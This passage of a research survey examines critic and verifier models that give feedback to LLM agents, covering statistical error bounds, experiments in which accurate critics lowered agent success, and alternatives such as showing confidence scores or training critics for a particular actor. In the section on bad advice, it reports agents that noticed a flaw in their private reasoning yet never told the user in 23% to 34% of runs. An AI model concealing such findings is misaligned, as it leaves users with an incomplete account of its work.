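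The error rates in their experiments were much closer to the limits. With both limits at 5%, the final rates were between 4.3% and 5.4% across three difficulty levels of maths problems and a set of small Sudoku puzzles. The experiments used different step sizes and starting thresholds for different settings, so tuning may partly explain why the rates were so close to the limits.

GPT-4o-mini solved the problems, and DeepSeek-Chat was the weak verifier. For maths, the strong verifier was GPT-4o, which was given the correct answer. For four-by-four Sudoku, GPT-4o-mini proposed one digit at a time, and the strong verifier was a program that compared each digit with the solution.

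| Sudoku policy | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Strong check on every digit | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Both limits at 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Both limits at 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Both limits at 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Both limits at 20% | 36.2% | 0.76 |
| Cheap verifier only | 33.6% | 0 |

With limits of 5%, the system used 61% fewer strong checks than the full policy and solved 2.1 points fewer puzzles. The savings were smaller on the hardest maths problems, where the system reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8 checks. The weaker verifier was less useful on these problems. Its AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.88 on the easiest problems, and more of its scores were in the middle of the scale.

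Both strong verifiers had access to the right answer. If a developer instead uses a larger model as the strong check, the guarantee limits disagreement with that model, even when the model is wrong.

### From answers to feedback

Kiyani and colleagues apply their policy to answers and didn't test it on a critic's feedback. A system can apply it to feedback by treating each piece as the answer under review. The system then passes accepted feedback to the actor, withholds rejected feedback, and first runs a stronger check on doubtful feedback to see whether the reported error exists. For example, if the feedback is that a function fails on empty input, the system can run the function on empty input before interrupting the actor.

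In this translation, α limits the share of false alarms that the filter passes unchecked, and β limits the share of correct feedback that it withholds unchecked. This α differs from Jung and colleagues' limit, which applies to the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong.

The difference matters most for a poor critic. Suppose both error rates are 5% and the strong check is always right. If 600 of 1,000 pieces of feedback are right, the actor receives 570 right pieces and 20 false alarms, so 97% of what it reads is right. If only 100 are right, it receives 95 right pieces and 45 false alarms, so 68% is right. A developer who wants to limit the share of wrong feedback the actor reads therefore has to tighten α when the critic gets worse.

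Like other filters, the translated policy can't check feedback that the critic never wrote. A developer can avoid this by applying the original policy to the actor's steps, as in the Sudoku experiment. Every step then gets a score, including those the critic would have let through, and a doubtful approval can trigger a strong check. This can catch some missed errors, but the strong check must be able to judge a step rather than a specific complaint.

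### Sending uncertain ideas to a real test

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Less, Evolve More*, use a stronger check of this kind for agents that improve machine-learning programs. The only sure way to find out whether an agent's proposed change helps is to train and evaluate a model. Because this is expensive, they trained critics to predict whether a change will improve the program, make no difference or make it worse.

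The critic assesses each idea 16 times. If at most three votes differ from the majority, the system accepts the majority verdict. Otherwise, it runs the real test. On a benchmark of ideas with known outcomes, this rule sent about 30% of ideas to the test and caught about 70% of the critic's errors. Testing a random 30% would have caught only about 30% of them.

The remaining errors were among the untested ideas, on which the votes largely agreed. By these figures, their error rate was a little under half the critic's overall rate. Single assessments by the two trained critics were right 60.7% and 63.3% of the time, so if voting added little accuracy, about one in six of the untested verdicts was still wrong, which is a high rate for advice that goes directly to an actor.

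Bai and colleagues used the verdicts as rewards for training models to propose better ideas, a use that tolerates some noise. With a budget of 10,000 real tests, they could run about 110 training steps using the rule, compared with 40 when they tested every idea. The smaller trained model's average benchmark score rose from 19.6 to 25.2, and the larger one's rose from 19.3 to 24.6.

During this training, the rule sent 36.3% of ideas to the real test, compared with 30% on the benchmark. The rule has no statistical guarantee, and as this difference shows, a cut-off chosen on stored examples can behave differently on a working agent's output. Bai and colleagues also note that successful changes become rarer as a program improves, so a critic can score well just by predicting failure more often.

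### Guarantees inside an agent's run

The bound behind the 59 cases assumes that the labelled and new feedback are independent draws from the same source. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption by setting thresholds on answers from some chatbots and applying them to answers from others. The method still met its targets in more than 90% of splits, although at a target of 90% agreement it judged only 31.8% of comparisons.

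A feedback filter changes its own inputs. Suppose a developer collects labelled feedback from runs in which the actor received every critique. Once the filter withholds some critiques, the actor takes different actions and reaches different pages, so the critic comments on situations that were rare or absent in the sample. The error rate among feedback that scores above the threshold may then rise or fall. To get a valid bound on it, the developer can fix the threshold, collect new runs with the filter in place, and label the feedback that passes. If that bound misses the target and the developer changes the threshold, the runs change again and the developer needs to label a new sample.

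Feedback within a task is also rarely independent. A critic that misreads the instructions may repeat the same false complaint at every step. Suppose 59 correct pieces of feedback come from only ten tasks. At the extreme, if each task's feedback is either all right or all wrong, the sample contains only ten independent observations, and the upper bound on the error rate is 26% instead of 5%. Drawing one piece of feedback at random from each task solves this problem, but a 5% bound then requires at least 59 tasks in which some feedback passes.

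Selective Strong Verification handles both problems better, because its proof allows each answer to depend on earlier verdicts. But it needs strong checks for as long as it runs, and it limits errors only on average over the whole stream. If a fifth of the wrong answers come from hard tasks, the system could accept 25% of those and none of the others and still meet a 5% limit. Kiyani and colleagues list this as a limitation of their policy, which uses only the score and not the task.

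Even a guarantee that every verdict is correct doesn't ensure that the agent completes the task. In the Sudoku experiment, the system checked every digit against the solution and never accepted a wrong one, yet it solved only 44.2% of the puzzles because the model still had to come up with the right digits. In other settings, a limit on wrong feedback can be stricter than necessary, since an actor that rechecks its work may recover from most false alarms.

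A developer who cares about damaged tasks can apply the same bound to tasks instead of feedback by running each task with and without the filtered critic and counting corruptions. If there are none in 59 independently chosen tasks, the corruption rate across all tasks is below 5% with 95% confidence. Su and Su's upper limit of 2.9% is a similar bound, but it covers only questions that the actor first answered correctly. Counting whole tasks also removes the problem of dependent steps, because each task contributes one result. However, an agent's results vary from run to run, so some apparent corruptions will be tasks that would have failed on a second attempt without the critic.

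## Why an accurate critic can still make an agent worse

A critic can predict failure accurately and still lower an agent's success rate, because a warning helps only if the agent responds to it well. In *The Intervention Paradox*, a study by Vasudev and colleagues, a critic with an AUROC of 0.94 cut one actor's success on HotpotQA by 26 percentage points.

### Recoveries and disruptions

Vasudev and colleagues run every task with and without the critic and count recoveries and disruptions, which are the same as Su and Su's repairs and corruptions. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without the critic, r the share of those failures that become successes, and d the share of successes that become failures. Then

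change in success = p·r − (1 − p)·d

This is positive when p·r is greater than (1 − p)·d. Adding p·d to both sides gives p(r + d) > d, which leads to the condition given earlier for when a critic helps:

p > d / (r + d)

In one run of 100 HotpotQA questions, Qwen-3-8B got 58 right on its own. With the critic, 11 of those 58 became failures and 7 of the other 42 became successes, so d was 0.19 and r was 0.17. At these rates, the critic raises success only if the actor's failure rate is above d/(d + r), or 0.53. The actor's failure rate was 0.42, so success fell from 58% to 54%.

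The same actor did much worse on ALFWorld. In a 50-task pilot, it failed 89% of the time without the critic, with r = 0.12 and d = 0.56. The limit is 0.56/0.68 = 0.82, and the expected change is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045, a gain of about 4.5 points. With the critic, more than half of the successes became failures, but there were so few successes to lose that the recoveries outweighed the losses.

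On the tasks used to measure r and d, the formula gives the same answer as comparing the two success rates. Using it to predict results on other tasks requires assuming that r and d will stay the same.

### Results for three actors

When the predicted chance of failure was above 0.6, the system either rolled back the actor's latest action or kept it and added a warning that it might lead to failure. In either case, the actor got no explanation of what was wrong. The actor could take at most 15 actions, and the critic could intervene at most three times.

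Vasudev and colleagues tested both versions with and without temperature scaling, which they fitted separately for each actor. They used 100 HotpotQA questions, 30 GAIA questions and 202 ALFWorld tasks, with three runs of each. The critic was trained on HotpotQA and GAIA runs but not on ALFWorld. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Benchmark and actor | No critic | Rollback | Rollback, calibrated | Warning | Warning, calibrated |
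|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 53.3 | 54.7 | 51.3 | 49.7 |
| HotpotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 68.7 | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| HotpotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 34.7 | 36.7 |
| GAIA, Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 14.5 | 12.2 | 8.9 | 10.0 |
| GAIA, GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 23.3 | 27.8 | 23.3 | 31.1 |
| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 12.2 | 14.4 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 7.9 | 6.9 | 8.6 | 7.8 |
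| ALFWorld, GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 15.0 | 15.3 | 13.4 |
| ALFWorld, MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 16.6 | 15.8 | 15.3 | 16.5 |

On HotpotQA and GAIA, the critic lowered success in 23 of 24 comparisons and left it unchanged in the other. Even with the least harmful version of the critic, MiniMax's success fell by 26 points on HotpotQA and 30 on GAIA. On ALFWorld, the largest gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen.

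Many of the smaller gaps could be chance. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect changes of about 5 points on HotpotQA, 12 on GAIA and 4 on ALFWorld. MiniMax's losses are far beyond those limits, and Qwen's losses from warnings on HotpotQA are slightly beyond them. The ALFWorld gain is not beyond its limit, and its p-value of 0.014 apparently isn't corrected for the four versions tested. With that correction, the best of the four would need a p-value below 0.0125.

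### Was it the timing, the threshold or the wording?

Vasudev and colleagues found that Qwen scored 57% on HotpotQA when working alone. It scored 49% when the system intervened at random steps, about as often as the critic did, and 51% when the critic chose the steps. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from interrupting Qwen at all, and the critic's accuracy made little difference.

Changing the threshold didn't remove the harm. Qwen scored 51% with a threshold of 0.6, 54% with 0.7, 52% with 0.8 and 48% with 0.9. The drop at 0.9 is odd, because a higher threshold means fewer interruptions, which should bring success back towards 57%. The differences are probably mostly noise, since the main experiment got 54.7% with the same 0.6 setting. These results give little reason to prefer 0.7 and no sign that the critic would help at any threshold.

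With the threshold fixed at 0.6, temperature scaling works like a change of threshold. For GLM, the fitted temperature was 8.81, so a calibrated score of 0.6 corresponds to a raw score of 0.97, and interventions fell from 2.50 to 0.73 per task. For MiniMax, the temperature was 1.05, and interventions barely changed (2.78 to 2.71). On GAIA, calibration raised success in five of six comparisons. On ALFWorld, it lowered success in five of six, by less than 2 points each time, perhaps because it suppressed useful interventions.

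The number of interruptions can't explain why MiniMax collapsed. Without calibration, GLM received nearly as many interruptions, yet with rollback its performance on HotpotQA didn't drop.

On HotpotQA, every disruption was on a question that the actor alone had answered within its first two steps. For example, when asked which star of *Roseanne* is in *Scream 2*, the actor immediately proposed the correct answer, Laurie Metcalf. The critic objected, so the actor started searching. The critic then objected to the search, and the actor eventually ran out of steps without submitting an answer. The share of MiniMax's HotpotQA runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%, which is more than enough to account for its whole drop in performance. Submitting the actor's last proposed answer when it ran out of steps might have avoided much of this drop.

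Because of these cases, Vasudev and colleagues advise against intervening early. Allowing interventions only after step 5 gave 53% on HotpotQA, about as good as the critic's best threshold. But on ALFWorld, late intervention eliminated the gain. Qwen completed 5.8% of tasks alone, 5.8% with late warnings, and 4.3% with late rollbacks. An actor limited to 15 actions may have too few left to use a late correction.

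The team also removed the text from the warnings. This raised Qwen's success rate with warnings from 49.7% to 52.0% and slightly lowered GLM's. The Qwen result is puzzling because a warning with no text should leave the actor's success rate unchanged at 57%. Either the textless version also affected the actor in some other way, or gaps of 5 points can arise by chance in this set-up.

Finally, they had the actor's own model write a message suited to the situation. Qwen's success with warnings rose to 54.0%, still below its score without a critic, and MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. It's unclear how much diagnosis these messages contained. The published template includes the predicted chance of failure and a request for a different approach, but doesn't name an error.

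### The ceiling for a perfect critic

Vasudev and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the critic intervened only in runs that were going to fail. There would be no disruptions, so the gain would be p·r. They compared this with running each HotpotQA task twice and always choosing the better attempt.

| Actor | No critic | Perfect prediction of failure | Perfect choice between two attempts |
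|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

They conclude that better prediction would help little, and that choosing between finished attempts is often safer. A larger critic didn't predict better, probably because the training data covered too few kinds of task. Their best version with 14 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.927, compared with 0.936 for the 0.6-billion-parameter one.

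However, this ceiling assumes a critic that predicts failures perfectly but sends only a vague message. Qwen's gain of 7.7 points implies that it recovered from 18% of its failures (r = 0.18) when told to think again. If a good diagnosis could fix half of its failures, the ceiling would be 21 points.

Choosing the better of two attempts also requires a full second run and a perfect judge. When one attempt succeeded and the other failed, the real critic picked the successful one in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen. Its total of 9 out of 19 is no better than chance. The sample is tiny, but the result is surprising for a critic with an AUROC of 0.98 on Qwen's runs.

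### Recognising a hard task

A likely explanation is that the critic had learned which tasks are hard rather than which runs are going wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two coding tasks. An agent attempts each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignores the runs and gives every attempt its task's failure rate as a score has an AUROC of 0.90 over all twenty attempts. Within either task its AUROC is 0.5, because all ten attempts get the same score.

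AUROC compares each failed run with each successful one. In the repeated-run data that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, more than 99.9% of those pairs came from different tasks. On one set of coding runs, a score based only on how often the agent failed each task reached an AUROC of 0.945 overall but 0.5 among runs of the same task. Predictors that read the early part of a run mostly reached only 0.50 to 0.55 within a task.

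They didn't test Vasudev and colleagues' critic, but it could easily have the same weakness. Its 1,372 test samples were steps from only 21 tasks. None of those tasks appeared in training, so the critic couldn't have memorised them, but it could have learned to recognise hard questions. Such a critic would object to a correct first answer because the question was hard, which fits both the early disruptions and the small advantage over random timing.

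Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, found much the same for coding agents. Their tests included a fine-tuned model of the same size and family as Vasudev and colleagues' critic. Once they knew how hard each task was and which model had attempted it, adding a predictor that read the run gave no measurable improvement. (Assunção worked on both studies, so they aren't fully independent.)

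The evidence suggests that the early signal is weak but not absent. In Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' coding data, the AUROC within a task rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten, and it tended to be higher for weaker agents.

Even a correct alarm can come at a bad time. Duan, Jia and Chen (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors by agents on web and computer-use tasks. The agents recovered from 725 of them without help, often within a few steps. A critic that interrupts at every error would therefore interrupt many agents that were about to fix the problem themselves.

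### Changes that would have happened anyway

Agents' results vary from run to run, so some of the recoveries and disruptions in these experiments probably had nothing to do with the critic. In the comparison above, choosing the better of two Qwen attempts adds 11 points, which implies that two runs of 100 tasks with no critic would show about 11 apparent disruptions and 11 apparent recoveries. A smaller analysis by Vasudev and colleagues implies about 5 of each. The HotpotQA example had 11 disruptions and 7 recoveries, so chance could account for a large part of both. Using the same random seed can reduce this variation, but once the critic's message changes the actor's input, the two runs can also differ by chance.

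A high disruption rate can therefore mislead when the actor is weak. Suppose an actor succeeds 10% of the time purely by luck and the critic has no effect. A second run would fail on 90% of the tasks the first one solved, so d would be 0.9 and r 0.1. The limit would equal the failure rate, 0.9, and the formula would correctly give a change of zero. The pilot's d of 0.56 thus doesn't establish that the critic ruined half of Qwen's good runs, and only the net change is informative.

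Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, remove most of this noise. They copy an ALFWorld run at a chosen moment and continue it with and without an intervention, an extra "look" action that gives the actor a fresh description of its surroundings. The actor, Qwen3-14B, always picks the most likely next token, so its choices are not random. In some runs, they first show the actor an observation that is two actions out of date.

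| Observation before the intervention | Recoveries | Disruptions | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 6 | −3.8 points |
| Out of date | 17 | 10 | +6.6 points |

Each row covers the same 106 tasks. The intervention seems to help when there was an error to correct and hurt when there wasn't, although both changes are small enough to be due to chance. In a second set of 100 tasks, the changes were 0 and +4 points. The clearest result is that just looking again at correct information made the actor fail six of the 93 tasks it normally solved, a larger loss than chance would explain.

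Xiao and colleagues then trained a system to decide when to intervene. It estimates the actor's chance of success if left alone, p₀, and after the intervention, p₁. From these it calculates

(1 − p₀)·p₁ − λ·p₀·(1 − p₁)

The first part is high when the actor is likely to fail alone and succeed with help, and the second is high when the reverse is true. If λ is 1, the expression simplifies to p₁ − p₀, the expected gain that a feedback filter should ideally use. Xiao and colleagues set λ to 2 to make the system more cautious. The system also intervened only when it estimated that both an error and a failure were likely enough.

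On 75 new tasks, each run under four conditions, predicting whether an intervention would help raised success from 70.3% to 73.3%, with 11 recoveries and 2 disruptions. A simpler system that only detected faulty observations, and intervened about as often, gained 2.0 points. The 1-point difference could be chance, so predicting the benefit of an intervention is promising but not yet clearly better than detecting errors.

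### A warning compared with a diagnosis

*RIPPLE* (2026) offers evidence that the content of a critique matters a great deal. The experiment held a coding agent's run fixed up to a certain point and changed only the critique inserted there. Compared with no critique, a full diagnosis with a suggested direction raised the agent's recovery rate by 23.1 points, while a generic critique of similar length and style raised it by 2.2 points. A fluent critique that pointed in the wrong direction lowered it by 14.2 points.

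Vasudev and colleagues' warning is closest to the generic critique, so its low recovery rate isn't surprising. If we use the other two figures as the gain and loss in the earlier rule, a diagnosis is worth passing on when it is more than 38% likely to be right (14.2/37.3). This threshold is lenient, but it covers only runs that had already gone wrong, so it leaves out the harm from false alarms about correct work, which caused the trouble on HotpotQA.

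The difference between a warning and a diagnosis may also help explain why GA-Rollback did so much better. On its own, Li and colleagues' Qwen2.5-14B actor failed only 22% of ALFWorld tasks, far below the 82% limit from Vasudev and colleagues' pilot, yet the full system raised its success by 9.8 points. Disruptions can only reduce the gain, so the system must have recovered at least 45% of the failures (9.8/21.7), compared with 12% in the pilot. Its critic explains which actions were wrong, and the actor returns to the earliest of them instead of undoing only the latest. GA-Rollback also differs in its confidence filter and six-action wait, without which most of the gain disappeared.

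The size of Vasudev and colleagues' critic probably doesn't explain why it can make an agent worse. A slightly smaller critic, with 0.5 billion parameters, raised GA-Rollback's success rate from 78.3% to 82.8% on ALFWorld and from 34.0% to 38.4% on WebShop.

The actors may matter more. Li and colleagues' main comparison uses an actor that chooses actions without writing out its reasoning. When they let Qwen2.5-14B reason before each action, it completed 89.6% of ALFWorld tasks with no critic, the same as GA-Rollback in the main comparison. Adding GA-Rollback to this reasoning actor lowered its success to 83.6%. Across three models, adding it to a reasoning actor lowered success in five of six comparisons on ALFWorld and WebShop. The exception was GPT-4o on WebShop, which rose from 21.0% to 28.5%. Li and colleagues suggest that the actor's reasoning and the critic's can conflict.

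Vasudev and colleagues built their agents with smolagents, a framework in which agents normally reason before they act. The contrast may therefore arise partly because GA-Rollback's critic supplied reasoning that its actor lacked, while Vasudev and colleagues' critic interrupted actors that were already reasoning. No experiment has separated this possible cause from the differences in message, timing and step limits.

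### Testing the critic before deployment

Vasudev and colleagues recommend running a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks and deploying the critic only if the failure rate exceeds the limit by a safety margin.

They warn against applying a pilot's rates to a different kind of task, and their own figures support this. Their pooled counts for HotpotQA and GAIA give a limit of 0.37 for GLM and 0.56 for Qwen. GLM failed 66% of GAIA tasks and Qwen failed 81%, so the rule predicts that the critic would help both actors there, but every version of it lowered their success. (The pooled counts also imply an overall gain for both actors, which contradicts the main results, so they may contain an error.)

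A small pilot detects a large loss more reliably than a modest gain. The ALFWorld pilot's percentages match 150 runs, three for each task, with 16 recoveries and 9 disruptions. That is a net gain of 7 runs, or 4.7 points, with a standard error of about 3.3 points. In the full experiment, rollback gained 2.1 points without calibration and 1.1 with it. A pilot of this size would easily have revealed MiniMax's 26-point loss. But if about one run in six changes its outcome, as in this pilot, a developer would need roughly 750 pairs of runs to distinguish a true gain of 3 points from no gain.

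## Alternatives to withholding feedback

A hard cut-off makes sense if the actor would follow any feedback it reads, but if it can judge feedback for itself, the cut-off discards information the actor could have used.

In the earlier example, correct feedback raises the chance of success by 0.3 and wrong feedback lowers it by 0.6. An actor that follows every critique would lose 15 percentage points on average from one that is only 50% likely to be right, so the filter should withhold it. But if the actor checks critiques first, confirms 80% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones, and follows only those it confirms, it gains 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.09 on average. Withholding the critique then forgoes a gain of 9 percentage points. The actor may also have information that the critic lacks, such as the contents of a page missing from the critic's input.

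Developers can reduce bad feedback at the source by prompting the critic more carefully or running a stronger check. They can also let the actor weigh the feedback, train the critic to write feedback the actor can use, or choose between finished attempts instead of interrupting the actor.

### How well actors discount bad advice

The main argument for a cut-off is that actors often follow bad advice. In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) added a plausible but wrong suggestion, phrased as an opinion ("I think the issue is in..."), to tasks from six benchmarks. Scores fell in 29 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 67.4% to 36.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8's fell only from 67.9% to 61.7%.

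A general warning about misleading suggestions cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's relative loss on Terminal-Bench from 47% to 18%, but made no difference to its loss on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. On a customer-service benchmark, the Gemini agents usually noted the flaw in their private reasoning, but in 23% to 34% of those runs they never told the user.

This is a harder test than feedback from most critics would be. The suggestions came from users, whom models learn to obey, and for most benchmarks a model that knew the correct answer wrote them to mislead. The ability to run tests also protected the agents, which solved 50% to 61% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks even when instructed to follow the wrong suggestion.

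Other evidence suggests models can assess advice better than they use it. In *Under the Influence* (2026), agents estimated the value of an advised action before seeing its result. Their estimates averaged 0.54 for helpful advice and −0.47 for harmful advice, yet harmful advice still swayed them. Asking an agent to assess a critique before acting on it might help.

Models can also give criticism too much weight. Suppose a model is 90% sure of one of two answers, and an adviser who is right 80% of the time picks the other. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to 69%. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) compared a model's reactions with Bayes' rule and found that contrary advice lowered the model's confidence too much.

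Showing the actor a confidence score might correct this, but only if the actor can use the score to decide well. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested seven models on 324 scenarios in which a model works with unreliable partners and the best choice is known exactly. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 97% of scenarios, while the other six did so in 57% to 82%.

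In 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities of their partners' hidden states, which no real critic could provide. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of eight but made five new ones, so each model gained one good decision overall.

### Showing the scores to the agent

*CALVERT* (Vinod, Ding and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) gives a question-answering agent two kinds of score and lets it decide how to use them. The system splits a question into smaller ones. At each turn the agent can accept its current answer, search for more evidence, rewrite the answer from the evidence it has, or split the question further.

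Before each choice, the prompt shows a score for the model's confidence in its current answer and a grounding score for how well the evidence supports that answer. The confidence score combines the share of repeated samples that agree with the model's own yes-or-no judgement, which is adjusted for how it rates competing answers. For the grounding score, a separate 7-billion-parameter verifier breaks the answer into claims and checks each against the retrieved text. The agent receives the average and lowest claim scores. The prompt includes an explanation of what the scores mean but no threshold.

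In one example, the agent had to name the actress who played the girlfriend of Michael J. Fox's character in *Back to the Future*. Without grounding scores, it answered Elisabeth Shue, who took over the role in the sequel. When it had the scores, it kept searching because another wrong name scored only 0.35, and it reached the correct answer, Claudia Wells, which scored 0.93.

The team tested two models on 300 questions from each of four benchmarks. Questions in three of the benchmarks require facts from several sources, while those in the fourth, WiTQA, are about single facts.

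| Benchmark and model | F1 without scores | F1 with scores | Change in turns per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Mistral-24B | 67.9 | 65.2 | −2.61 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B | 71.1 | 72.5 | −1.26 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, Mistral-24B | 68.0 | 70.8 | −0.60 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, Qwen3-32B | 66.0 | 69.7 | −1.87 |
| MuSiQue, Mistral-24B | 32.7 | 34.7 | +0.23 |
| MuSiQue, Qwen3-32B | 42.6 | 42.4 | −0.64 |
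| WiTQA, Mistral-24B | 87.5 | 89.2 | +0.30 |
| WiTQA, Qwen3-32B | 82.2 | 86.9 | +0.25 |

F1 rose in six of the eight cases, but only two gains (Qwen on 2WikiMultihopQA and WiTQA) are clearly larger than chance would explain. Mistral's loss on HotpotQA is also clearly larger than chance would explain. The number of turns changed more clearly than F1 did. The agent usually took fewer turns on the harder questions, where it had been searching too much, and it searched more on WiTQA, where it had relied too much on memory.

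Despite fewer turns, total computation was 2.6 to 3.5 times as high in the four cases the team measured, because producing the scores takes so much work.

Vinod and colleagues also replaced the rule for when to search in five existing systems with the confidence score. On 100 HotpotQA questions, F1 rose from 45.1 to 60.5 in TARG, from 51.0 to 58.7 in SeaKR and from 38.8 to 41.0 in Verify-and-Edit. It rose by 1.4 points in Self-Ask and fell by 1.0 in SUGAR, which took 34 fewer actions in total. The three systems with the largest gains each took 22 to 36 more actions, so they may have improved partly by searching more often, not just at better times.

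Removing one kind of score at a time gave a striking result for Qwen3-32B on 2WikiMultihopQA.

| Scores shown | F1 | Turns per question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 7.36 |
| Confidence only | 39.2 | 8.44 |
| Grounding only | 60.4 | 6.04 |
| Both | 69.7 | 5.49 |

With only the confidence score, the agent kept rewriting answers and splitting questions until it ran out of turns. It therefore lost 27 points without the evidence score, even though the confidence score was reasonably well calibrated (its ECE was 0.094 on a separate set of trivia questions). On WiTQA, the agent did about equally well with all three combinations of scores.

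The experiments didn't compare calibrated scores with uncalibrated ones, so they don't isolate the value of calibration. They also didn't test a fixed threshold on the same scores in the same agent, so they don't show that an agent uses the scores better than a simple rule would. The prompt with scores also included more advice on when to choose each action, and it let the agent write its own answer when accepting one. Some of the gains may come from those differences.

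Smaller models seem to need training to use the scores. Showing them to Qwen3-8B without training made it worse. After reinforcement learning on 1,600 questions, its F1 on 200 other questions was 45.6 with the scores and 39.7 without them, compared with 38.6 before training.

These scores all rate the agent's own answer. A developer could do the same with a critic by showing the agent each complaint with its confidence score and the evidence for it, but the effect might differ because a complaint also pushes the agent towards a particular action.

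### Training the critic for its reader

Another approach is to train the critic on what a particular actor does with its feedback. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) first compared critics and actors of different sizes on writing tasks. A judge model rated larger critics' critiques more highly, but on average they helped the same actor improve only slightly more than smaller critics' critiques did. Larger actors followed the same critiques more closely and improved more.

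The team therefore rewarded a critic for the whole exchange. A judge model reads the task, the first draft, the critique and the revision, and checks whether:

- the critique identifies a real and important weakness
- the revision follows the critique
- the revision improves on that particular point.

It also checks that the critique and revision stay faithful to the original task, then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which is the critic's reward. During training, the critic writes four critiques of each draft, and the actor revises the draft separately in response to each one. The critic learns to favour the highest-scoring critiques. Since all four share the same draft and actor, differences in score come mainly from the critiques.

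This reward avoids two mistakes. Rewarding only the final draft can credit a critique that the actor ignored, and rewarding only the critique can favour good advice that the actor can't carry out.

The next table gives the quality of Qwen3-8B's revisions on WritingBench, where its first drafts averaged 72.33.

| Feedback | Score after revision |
|---|---|
| None | 73.30 |
| Generic critique | 73.34 |
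| Trained critic's critique of a different draft | 72.88 |
| Untrained 120-billion-parameter critic | 73.82 |
| 8-billion-parameter critic rewarded for critique quality | 74.23 |
| 8-billion-parameter critic rewarded for the final draft | 74.44 |
| 8-billion-parameter critic rewarded for the whole exchange | 75.11 |

A second pass without a critique produced about a third of the gain from the best critic. A much larger, untrained critic added only half a point over that second pass. Critiques of the wrong draft led to worse results than no critique, so the content of the feedback mattered.

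Kim and colleagues then trained the actor on its improved drafts. The actor scored 75.96 with a critic trained for that actor, 75.08 with one trained for Qwen3-4B, and 74.62 with one trained for Llama-3.2-3B. When they updated the critic as the actor improved, the score rose to 76.72. A developer who replaces the actor may therefore need to retrain the critic as well as recalibrate its scores.

These were writing and research tasks, where nearly any draft can be improved. The critic comments on every draft, so it learns what to say but not when to stay silent. It would also need to learn the latter to avoid interrupting an agent halfway through a correct series of actions.

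### Fewer needless revisions of tool calls

*CAST* trains a critic not to reject correct actions. It studies customer-service agents, where a single wrong action, such as refunding the wrong purchase, may be impossible to undo. The critic checks each action before the agent takes it. If the critic rejects the action, the agent receives the reason and tries again.

To create training data, the researchers ran an agent five times on each of 500 retail tasks. A group of models then labelled every action, looking for invented details, broken company rules and wrong tools. These models could use information the agent lacked, such as the correct series of actions. The critic learned to reproduce their verdicts and reasons using only the information available to the agent at the time.

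GPT-4.1, prompted to act as a critic, rejected about two thirds of valid actions. Of all the actions it judged, it wrongly flagged 46.8% and correctly passed 24.0%. The trained critics, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, rejected about 18% and 15% of valid actions. They detected invented details much better than GPT-4.1 did, and the other two kinds of error roughly as well. After their feedback, the actor corrected its mistake in 82% to 88% of cases.

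Even these critics raise wrong objections that a filter would need to remove. About 24% of the actions they judged were faulty, so if they had flagged every faulty action, only 64% and 68% of their objections would have been right.

The next table gives the success of the same actor, Qwen3-32B, with different critics, averaged over four kinds of customer service.

| Critic | Success in a single run | Success in all four runs of a task |
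|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.1% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 17.9% | 6.3% |
| Trained, 4B | 31.8% | 15.9% |
| Trained, 8B | 30.4% | 19.5% |

The prompted critics did considerable harm, while the trained ones made the actor more consistent without raising its average success. Correcting most of the detected errors evidently wasn't enough for the actor to complete more tasks. The gain in consistency is uncertain, because two of the four areas have only 18 and 20 tasks, and one task in either changes the average by more than a point.

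The researchers also trained actors on successful runs that included the critic's feedback. Working alone, a trained 4-billion-parameter actor succeeded in all four runs on 16.5% of retail tasks. With the critic of the same size, it did so on only 9.6%, and the critic didn't improve this measure in any of the other three areas. At 8 billion parameters, adding the critic improved results in two areas and worsened them in two. An actor that has already learned from a critic may benefit less from its interruptions.

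### Measuring usefulness instead of truth

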